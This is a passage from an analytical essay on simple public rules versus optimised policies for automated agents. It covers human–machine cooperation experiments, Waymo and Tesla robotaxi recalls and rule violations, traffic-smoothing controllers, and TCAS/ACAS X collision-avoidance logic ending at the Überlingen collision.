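A further 30 pairs, all with messaging, changed systems after five rounds. When automatic steering came on, players stopped giving way almost at once. When it went off, they gave way no more often than the researchers would have expected with the aid still on, and they did not significantly change their driving or messaging. Only 15 pairs experienced the switch-off, and they had only five rounds to adapt. They had never driven together without the aid, so they had no earlier turn-taking habit to return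 to. The result shows that an aid can leave people slow to form a convention after it has gone, but not how quickly they would return to one they already had.

The follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared physical robot cars with virtual ones in 120 new pairs. Physical cars led people to communicate and reciprocate more. Automatic steering made them more self-interested, and when the researchers combined the two, the steering had the stronger effect. Both features improved performance.

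The steering aid followed one simple rule, which was to swerve off the road if the car got too close to an obstacle after the warning. Everyone also knew who had it. The experiments therefore show that machines can displace a human convention, but not that complexity is the cause, since no condition used an opaque controller. Automatic braking was just as simple, and people with that aid gave way more often, in 48.6 per cent of rounds compared with 34.6 per cent under manual driving without messages. The braking aid gave drivers more time to settle who would give way, whereas the steering aid settled it for them. A designer who wants to preserve human conventions has to consider which decisions a rule leaves to people as well as how simple it is.

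### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Telling people that their partner is a machine can reduce cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others, to separate the effect of the bot's behaviour from the effect of believing that the partner was a bot.

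In one experiment, people played a repeated game with either a bot or another person. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged selfishness. Counting both those who thought their partner was human and those who thought it was a bot, people cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with other people. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot. They cooperated more with a bot that passed as human than with a real human partner. They cooperated less with a bot that was labelled as one until late in the game, when cooperation between people had declined to the same level.

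The label made no significant difference in the first round, but by the second it did, even when the partner had just cooperated. The prejudice largely persisted when the researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human.

This loss comes from disclosing that a partner is a bot, which is different from publishing the rule it follows. Players in the experiment learned that they faced a bot but had to infer its strategy from its moves. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues limit their result to this kind of transparency. They also point out that a company cannot ask someone's permission for a bot to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy of deception, and the gain would need to be large to justify that.

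Other signals can reduce the penalty. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found that people cooperated as much with machines as with humans when the machine's virtual face expressed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides had cooperated. But in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) report that emotional expressions and human-like faces have generally had little effect.

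### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect less cooperation in return, or because they take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations against each other. Participants played each game once, with a person or with an AI agent that imitated how people play.

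In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or pass the decision to the second. The second player can then share, giving each side 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. When the first player was a person, 75 per cent of second players shared, compared with 34 per cent when it was an AI agent. Yet second players had expected both kinds of partner to trust them about equally often, at 79 per cent for people and 83 per cent for AI agents.

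| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

In the stag hunt, a player who expects her partner to cooperate earns 100 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. Defecting would give her more points than a machine partner but reduce her own winnings. The difference in how often players cooperated with people and with AI agents was not statistically significant, so a wish to outdo machines cannot explain the other results. Players took advantage of the AI agents when doing so benefited them, and Karpus and colleagues found that players felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI.

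At these rates, a machine that moves first and always passes the decision on would earn an average of 0.34 × 70, or about 24 points, which is less than the 30 it would get by ending the game. A human first player who always passed would earn about 52. A machine would gain by trusting people only if at least 43 per cent of them shared.

Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that it may be reasonable to take points from a program that has no use for them. Their traffic example is a self-driving car without passengers trying to join a queue. Pushing ahead of a car with people inside delays them, but another driver might still do it because she sees only a machine. Each game also lasted only one round, so the agents had no chance to respond.

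An always-cooperative machine does badly even over several rounds. Wang and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 people, some of whom played with agents built on language models. Players knew whether they faced a person or a machine. Before each of ten rounds, they exchanged messages with a new partner. The researchers made each agent selfish, cooperative or fair. Cooperative agents tried to help their partners, while fair agents balanced both sides' interests but slightly favoured their own.

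Despite the label, people cooperated about as much with the fair agents, which sometimes broke promises, as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, although those agents kept every promise and people considered them more trustworthy than human partners. Across all three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with those that broke promises occasionally and less with those that broke them often.

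The experiment weakens the case for hiding what a machine is, because labelling it honestly no longer had to reduce cooperation. It also suggests that people can be drawn to exploit a perfectly reliable machine. However, the agents differed in many ways besides keeping promises, so the broken promises may not be what made people cooperate. How much people cooperated correlated most closely with how much they believed other participants were cooperating, and they believed that others cooperated most with the fair agents. A convention of treating these agents well may have mattered more than any single agent's behaviour.

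Talking may also help. Karpus and colleagues cite *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, in which a robot that talked with its partners, without hiding that it was a robot, achieved more efficient cooperation than people did among themselves. People still cooperated with it less often than with one another.

### Choosing a machine's behaviour in advance

All these participants acted in the moment, whereas the owner of an automated car would choose its behaviour before setting out, as designers do with a social law. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch compared the two situations in a study of 1,225 volunteers, described in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The volunteers faced a social dilemma, in which each person's interest conflicts with the group's. Those who programmed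 a vehicle in advance chose more cooperative behaviour than those who made the decisions while driving.

Gratch told the institute that the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when someone else acts for them. The researchers' explanation is that planning ahead makes immediate rewards less prominent, so people give more weight to wider goals. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the effect persisted when participants could reprogram their vehicles along the way, and it also appeared in an abstract game without cars.

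*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found that people cooperated more when they programmed vehicles in advance. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a possible shared loss. Groups contributed more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for the participants, but the benefit was smaller when people and agents played in the same group.

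These results support deciding on rules beforehand and are evidence against the idea that people will always instruct their machines to behave selfishly. They are less informative about whether the rules should be simple or public, since a person can also choose the goals of an optimised system in advance. The cooperation was also conditional, since participants adjusted their programs to how others had behaved, as Cosmos reports. Drivers who routinely took advantage of polite vehicles might therefore lead owners to choose less polite settings.

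### Rules that respond to exploitation

If people exploit machines because the machines are predictable, keeping a machine's behaviour opaque might prevent this. A driver who cannot tell whether an automated car will yield has less reason to push in front of it. But this protection may weaken as people gain experience with a fleet of identical cars and learn when the cars yield.

A public rule can instead make the machine's behaviour depend on what its partner does. "Cooperate first, then copy what your partner did last time" is short enough for anyone to learn. In Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 70 points each, two defectors get 30 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 100. Let r be the chance that the same two players meet again after each round. Someone who always cooperates with a machine that follows this rule can expect 70/(1 − r) points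 in total. Someone who always defects gets 100 in the first round and 30 in each later round, for an expected total of 100 + 30r/(1 − r).

Cooperation pays better when r is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Above that threshold, alternating between defecting and cooperating does no better than steady cooperation. Publishing this rule therefore strengthens it, because a player who knows what will follow has less reason to experiment. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used a bot with a similar but more complicated strategy. People's cooperation with the bot stayed steady, while cooperation between people declined.

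On the road, the same two parties may never meet again. A fleet could share records and treat known offenders less generously, but its cars would then have to identify people wherever they went. Retaliation is also dangerous in the game of chicken, where punishing a driver who pushes ahead means refusing to swerve.

The chicken game in *Algorithm exploitation* gives an idea of how often a machine would have to refuse to give way so that people gain nothing by pushing ahead. Two players who give way get 70 points each. If only one does, that player gets 20 and the other 100, and if neither does, both get nothing. If the machine gives way with probability p, a person can expect 20 + 50p points from giving way and 100p from pushing ahead, so pushing ahead earns more whenever p is above 0.4. The machine would therefore have to refuse at least 60 per cent of the time, and if a person pushed ahead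 anyway, there would be at least a 60 per cent chance that both would get nothing.

A safe rule has to penalise people in some other way. A car could always brake to avoid a collision but record anyone who took its turn, and the authorities could fine the offender. In the same game, a person gains 30 points by pushing ahead of a machine that always gives way. If the authorities caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed 300 points to outweigh that gain. The rule for the car would remain short and public, like Tennenholtz's law for the two investors, but it would deter people only if the authorities could identify them. Drivers are much easier to identify than pedestrians because their cars have number plates.

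## Driverless cars on public roads

Fining drivers who push ahead of a polite car works only if somebody can establish whose turn it was. On public roads, that depends on written traffic law, unwritten habits, and the gestures of anyone directing traffic. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, deal with all three every day. Engineers train and tune the software that drives them, but the cars must still obey the same traffic law as everyone else. Their record shows how well such software follows public rules. Because robotaxis mostly drive individually in human traffic, it does not measure what fleets could gain by coordinating, as cars do at reservation-based crossings.

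### What the crash rates measure

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, publishes the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The totals in the first two rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo reports.

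| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from average human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Analysts give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent are never reported to the police.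 Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

A difference this large is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver on those streets, but it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from following rules. Waymo's cars stop at red lights, but they also have sensors on all sides and no driver who could be drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would also like a benchmark of sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would have to compare two versions of the same car, one that obeys the law strictly and one that copies common human habits.

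The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, to match police data, which also omit untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi stops unexpectedly and two other cars collide behind it, the crash does not count. Rear-end crashes, where unexpected braking would be most likely to show up, fell by much less than crashes at intersections. But there were still only about half as many as average drivers would have had, so any confusion the cars cause has not cancelled out their other advantages.

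### A human habit that the regulator refused

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping. Tesla built this habit into a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report to the US regulator NHTSA, the car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 kilometres an hour) if every road into the crossing had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less and the car had a clear enough view and detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to switch the feature off in 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

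Rolling through instead of stopping saved little time. A car that brakes and accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared takes 3.3 seconds to stop from 5.6 miles an hour and return to that speed. Covering the same distance at a steady 5.6 miles an hour takes 1.7 seconds. The full stop therefore adds about 1.7 seconds, plus any time the car stands still.

Tesla's feature was a small version of the proposal that agents should follow public rules near people and optimise elsewhere. Its weakness was that it relied on the car detecting anyone nearby. If the car missed a pedestrian behind a parked van, it would have kept moving, and she could not have known that it would not stop at the stop sign. As in the earlier calculation about machines that mistake people for other machines, a rare failure of detection can outweigh a saving of a second or two. The recall is a legal precedent, but someone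 who wants to regulate only outcomes could fairly object that the regulator banned the feature without any evidence that it hurt anyone.

### A whole fleet at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. California law has a simple rule that drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo's cars stalled at several intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

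eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the trouble to cars that did not know how to operate without working signals. Waymo's own account, in a blog post a few days later, is different. The cars did treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and with so many signals out at once, the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This explanation fits the events, but it comes from the company whose cars were stuck.

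An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can build. Suppose each of 800 cars reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for help one time in ten, which makes 40 requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, 20 workers can keep up. With only ten, the backlog initially grows by 20 cars a minute, and within five minutes about 100 cars are waiting at crossings. On a normal day, with one or two signals out, the same ten workers would have almost nothing to do.

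Human drivers do not depend on a shared helpdesk, so one driver's hesitation does not slow down drivers across the city. The case therefore supports simple fallback rules, provided that each car can follow them alone. Testing one car at one dark signal is not enough, because the cars had a sound rule but the safeguard around it failed when the whole fleet needed it at once.

### Cones, officers and school buses

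Another public rule that a learner picks up at once is that nobody may use a lane with cones across it. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates its software and returns to freeways |
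| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The spring dates come from the company's filing for a recall of 3,871 cars, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing gives two possible causes: the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If a car sees the cones but gives more weight to another danger, engineers can make the closure a firm limit, though no ranking of rules will help a car that doesn't recognise the closure. Waymo's update addressed both problems and also slowed the cars when they detected a possible construction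 zone.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the later recall report for the autumn incidents, including three that happened only days after the second update. That recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

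California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already banned Waymo from the state's freeways. It told Newsweek that the ban followed two incidents in the Bay Area (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). In one, which the Associated Press dates to 5 November (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. This was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well.

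Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. A regulator that looked only at crash rates would have had no reason to step in, and the company's published comparison excludes freeways. Because the rule was public, officials could identify each breach and act before a car hit a construction worker. Rules have this practical advantage over outcome targets when the harm is rare but severe.

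The second recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Drivers must obey an officer's gestures even if the light is green. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would assume that an instruction still held while a lorry passed in front of the officer. Engineers have to build in this assumption, which the law does not need to spell out for people. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

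The police manoeuvre on Highway 280 is harder to reduce to a rule. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that in a "traffic break" a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while workers clear debris. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but worked out on first seeing it that drivers should slow down and stay behind. Hogan concludes that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following. A legislature could write a short rule for traffic breaks, and engineers could program it. But nobody can list every improvised signal in advance, so a car that follows only listed rules will sometimes fail where a driver new to the area would cope. Learned software may eventually handle such cases better than hand-written rules, though it did not on this occasion.

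It can be hard to make software obey even a written rule, such as the one on stopping for school buses. Drivers must stop and stay stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 after a media report that a Waymo had come out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. In December, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped sometimes set off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions that Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses, which suggests that this reasonable goal may have competed with an absolute rule.

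In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. A rule that takes one sentence to explain to a person can take several rounds of engineering to implement in a car, and regulators have to check the car's behaviour on the road as well as the company's promise to comply.

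### When robotaxis from different companies meet

As fleets grow, robotaxis increasingly meet cars running another company's software. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a standoff in early November 2026. A passenger in a Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi, wrote that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his car, while a second Waymo came up behind. His photographs show the Cybercab boxed in. A week earlier, Herger posted a video of a three-way standoff between a Cybercab, a Waymo and a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company (*First Robotaxi Triell*, 2026).

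This evidence is thin. The Austin account rests on one passenger's posts, and Herger gives no location, cause or outcome for the other standoff. Neither account includes a company log or an official finding, and a few clips cannot show how often such standoffs happen. Herger suggests that companies trained their cars to deal with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. This explanation is plausible because separately trained Hanabi agents also play badly together, but the videos cannot confirm it.

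If the passenger's account is right, the Austin standoff began when the Waymo broke an existing rule by being in the wrong lane. The cars then had no agreed way to resolve it. Human drivers would wave, or one would reverse. The companies could agree, for example, that the car in the wrong lane backs up first or, if neither car can tell which one that is, that the car with more clear space behind it does. Each company could keep its own software for everything else. The rule would be most useful if it were public, because the next car in the queue may have a human driver who needs to know which robotaxi is about to reverse. Radio messages could resolve more complicated standoffs faster, but the human driver would not receive them.

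### Cars that hesitate and cars that always yield

A driverless car can confuse people even when it breaks no rule. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied about 18 hours of publicly posted video of Waymo and Tesla cars to examine how road users settle who goes first. They found cars not yielding when others expected them to, and not going when others yielded to them.

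In one video, a family is waiting at the kerb of a residential street. The car slows down and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back. No traffic rule would have prevented this misunderstanding. The family took the stop as an offer to let them cross, and the car then moved off without warning, so its movement was not what roboticists call legible.

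The videos show in detail how such misunderstandings unfold, but not how common they are, because people are more likely to post unusual moments than ordinary ones. They also show software that both companies have since replaced many times. Still, they suggest a simple public rule that traffic law mostly lacks: once a car has stopped for someone, it should stay stopped until that person has crossed or clearly declined to.

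People may take advantage of a car that reliably stops for pedestrians. Millard-Ball made this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), treating a street crossing as a game of chicken. A pedestrian saves time by stepping out but risks injury if the driver fails to stop. Human drivers might not stop because they may be distracted, drunk or aggressive. If automated cars always stop, the risk almost disappears and pedestrians can cross wherever they like.

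In an invented example, a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in two minutes. If pedestrians step out 12 times in that kilometre and each stop adds five seconds, the journey takes three minutes, or 50 per cent longer. Millard-Ball considers several possible results. Cities may come to favour people on foot, authorities may respond with barriers and stricter enforcement, or travellers may keep driving themselves because human drivers get through faster. Whether the first result counts as exploitation depends on who one thinks the street is for.

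Field evidence is limited. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so the car looked empty, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People generally managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. They did not act as if they could safely ignore the car. But they were meeting it for the first time, whereas Millard-Ball's argument concerns what people do once they have learned that the cars always stop. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries gives pedestrians more reason to rely on its cars stopping, but it does not show whether they have begun to step out more often.

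Companies can respond by making their cars less deferential. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive because very cautious driving was disrupting traffic. This may save time, but each change also affects people who had learned how the cars used to drive, much as an update to a prediction system can set back a doctor who has learned when to trust it. A published rule about when cars yield would let a company make them more assertive without leaving pedestrians to discover the change for themselves.

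### Steadying traffic with a few cars

Automated cars can also help human drivers who know nothing about them. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards through the queue. Stern and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether a single automated car could smooth such waves. They had more than 20 cars drive round a 260-metre single-lane ring, and waves appeared without any obstacle.

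One of the controllers they tested follows a short rule. Let g be the gap to the car in front, v that car's speed, and U a target speed close to the traffic's average speed, with v no higher than U. The controller uses three distances, g₁ < g₂ < g₃, which grow when the automated car is closing in.

- If g is at most g₁, stop.
- Between g₁ and g₂, drive at v(g − g₁)/(g₂ − g₁), which rises from zero to the speed of the car in front.
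- Between g₂ and g₃, drive at v + (U − v)(g − g₂)/(g₃ − g₂), which rises to the target speed.
- Beyond g₃, drive at U.

Suppose the target is 7 metres a second, the car in front is doing 5, and the gap is halfway between g₂ and g₃. The automated car drives at 6. When the car in front speeds away, the automated car holds its target speed and lets the gap open, which absorbs the next slowdown before it reaches the cars behind. A human driver tends to chase the car in front and then has to brake.

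In the most successful run, total fuel use fell by about 40 per cent, hard braking fell from roughly nine events per vehicle-kilometre to almost none, and about 14 per cent more traffic passed each point. The other drivers did not have to learn a new convention. In another run, a trained human driver damped the wave by following a similar strategy, so the benefit did not require a machine to be in control. However, the ring had only one lane, and on a real motorway other drivers can cut into the gap.

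In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities, carmakers and public agencies tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 cars in the morning rush hour. The system was much more complicated than the ring-road rule. A central planner used live traffic data to send out target speeds, and controllers on the cars, some trained by reinforcement learning, determined how each car followed them. Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*, estimated that energy use around the controlled cars fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Drivers close behind these cars seemed to benefit most.

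That figure is less certain than the ring-road results, because the researchers inferred fuel use from recorded movements and traffic on an open motorway varies for many other reasons. We also can't tell from the two percentages whether the learned system works better than the short rule, because the roads and traffic were so different. Both methods looked much the same to the drivers behind, who saw a car that kept a steady speed and left a little more room than usual.

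## Collision avoidance in the air and at sea

The drivers behind the steady cars on Interstate 24 did not need to understand how those cars chose their speeds. Airline pilots rely on a computer in a similar way when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The computer works out whether they should go up or down, and a recorded voice tells them in a few words. Engineers first wrote the computer's logic by hand. They later developed an optimised table to replace it but kept the instructions the same, so aviation offers an unusually direct comparison between hand-written and optimised logic.

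This equipment is the last of several layers of protection. The first is a convention anyone can learn: eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Air traffic controllers resolve most remaining conflicts. The collision avoidance system acts mainly in the final minute before a possible crash.

### How TCAS II chooses an instruction

Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, outline its logic:

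1. The computer projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it alerts the pilots to the traffic or, when the threat is serious, issues a "resolution advisory", which is an instruction about vertical speed.
2. To choose a direction, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing the pilots five seconds to react. It picks whichever leaves more vertical distance.
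3. To choose a strength, it projects each instruction available in that direction and picks the gentlest one that leaves enough distance.

Suppose the aircraft need 400 feet between them and the computer has chosen the downward direction for one of them. Limiting its climb to 500 feet a minute would not create enough separation, and neither would stopping the climb, but descending at 1,500 feet a minute would, so its pilots hear "Descend, descend".

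The outline is simple, but the full logic has many more rules for handling sensor errors, late reactions and encounters with several aircraft. No pilot could apply these rules in the time available, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the others. Hand-written code can therefore be hard to understand for the people who depend on it and, to some extent, for those who maintain it.

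TCAS still works well. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it made a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one of the two aircraft carried it, and about 62 times less likely if both carried it and their pilots followed the advisories.

### Replacing the rules with a table

As skies grew busier, TCAS issued more and more advisories that nobody needed. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that about half of the advisories recorded in the United States came from aircraft whose pilots could see each other and were deliberately flying 500 feet apart in height. Its designated successor, ACAS X, looks up its advisories in a table of numbers, which the designers compute in advance:

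1. They describe each situation, or state, by five quantities: the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The table may need as many as 10 million states.
2. They set costs. A near collision costs a great deal. Issuing an advisory costs a little, and so does strengthening or reversing one.
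3. They estimate how likely each advisory is to lead from one state to another. The estimates allow for random movements by the other aircraft and for pilots who react slowly.
4. They start at the moment of a possible collision and work backwards, one time step at a time, using a method called dynamic programming.

At each step, the expected cost of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

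where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best choice in that state. The calculation for the 2012 version took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 5 for an advisory. In one state, staying silent leads to a collision 20 times in 1,000, and a climb advisory leads to a collision once in 1,000. The expected penalty is 20 for silence and 5 + 1 = 6 for the climb advisory, so the advisory is better. If silence led to a collision only 3 times in 1,000, its expected penalty would be 3 and the pilots would get no advisory.

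In flight, the computer repeats the look-up every second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages the table's penalties over the states the aircraft might be in. Suppose descending has a penalty of 6 if the other aircraft is above and 40 if it is below, while waiting has a penalty of 12 either way. If the sensors give a 75 per cent chance that the other aircraft is above, the average penalty for descending is 14.5, so the computer waits. At 90 per cent, the average falls to 9.4, and the computer tells the pilots to descend.

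When two level aircraft are at almost the same height, the table also sometimes favours waiting until it is clearer which will be higher. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, but they could explain the pattern once they plotted part of the table. An engineer can understand a small part of the policy by studying it, but a pilot in an emergency has no time to do that.

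### What optimisation gained and lost

In simulations, the 2012 prototype had a 47 per cent lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40 per cent fewer advisories overall. The numbers of advisories in three kinds of normal flight show that it did not improve on TCAS in every situation.

| Situation | TCAS | ACAS X prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft level, 500 feet apart in height | 42,079 | 18,598 |
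| Aircraft level or levelling off, 1,000 feet apart | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

The prototype did worse on parallel approaches because the designers had left them out of the model they used for optimisation. An optimised policy can perform poorly in any situation its model represents badly. Similarly, the simulated gains at crossings run by radio depend on whether the model includes pedestrians.

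People who helped develop ACAS X wrote both of these accounts, so a separate evaluation is useful. EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic organisation, tested ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) found that ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS when pilots followed their advisories and about 47 per cent safer when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories.

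TCAS was slightly safer than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had collision avoidance equipment. It also issued advisories in 97 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 85 per cent for ACAS Xa. In the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations found no harm to safety. But with ACAS Xa, a pilot who sees another aircraft nearby can be less sure of receiving an instruction. EUROCONTROL recommended that training material warn pilots about this.

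### What stayed simple

ACAS Xa chooses from the same vertical instructions as TCAS. The ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, also specifies the same alerts and cockpit presentation, so pilots do not have to learn new instructions or alerts when the logic changes.

The two aircraft also coordinate in the same way. The one with the lower identification number chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message, either "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend". The other may then choose any manoeuvre compatible with that message, so if one aircraft descends, the other climbs.

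The two aircraft could share all their sensor data and compute the best joint manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that letting one aircraft choose first is suboptimal by comparison, but it needs less computing and communication. It also lets an aircraft with the new system coordinate with one that still has TCAS, which matters because both will be flying for many years. The designers had a strong optimiser but chose to keep a simple convention between machines and accept some loss of performance, which Katz and colleagues do not quantify.

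The convention works well because vertical manoeuvres have only two directions. Some unmanned aircraft climb too slowly to rely on height alone, so their version of ACAS X also tells them to turn. Two aircraft should turn the same way if they meet head-on, for instance both to the right, but in opposite directions if one is overtaking the other. When their paths cross, the best combination of turns is less clear. The designers therefore computed a second table to choose the message, which is still as short as "Do Not Turn Left".

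Short instructions can still mislead people. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots needed to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead. The next version replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which is about as short but tells pilots what to do. Investigators found the fault by monitoring real flights.

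### Two authorities over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths near Lake Constance. Both had TCAS. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the Tupolev's crew heard "Climb, climb" as the Boeing's crew heard "Descend, descend". Within seconds, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided over the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

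Either plan might have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. TCAS would have sent one aircraft up and the other down, while the controller planned for the Tupolev to pass beneath the Boeing, which would stay level. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

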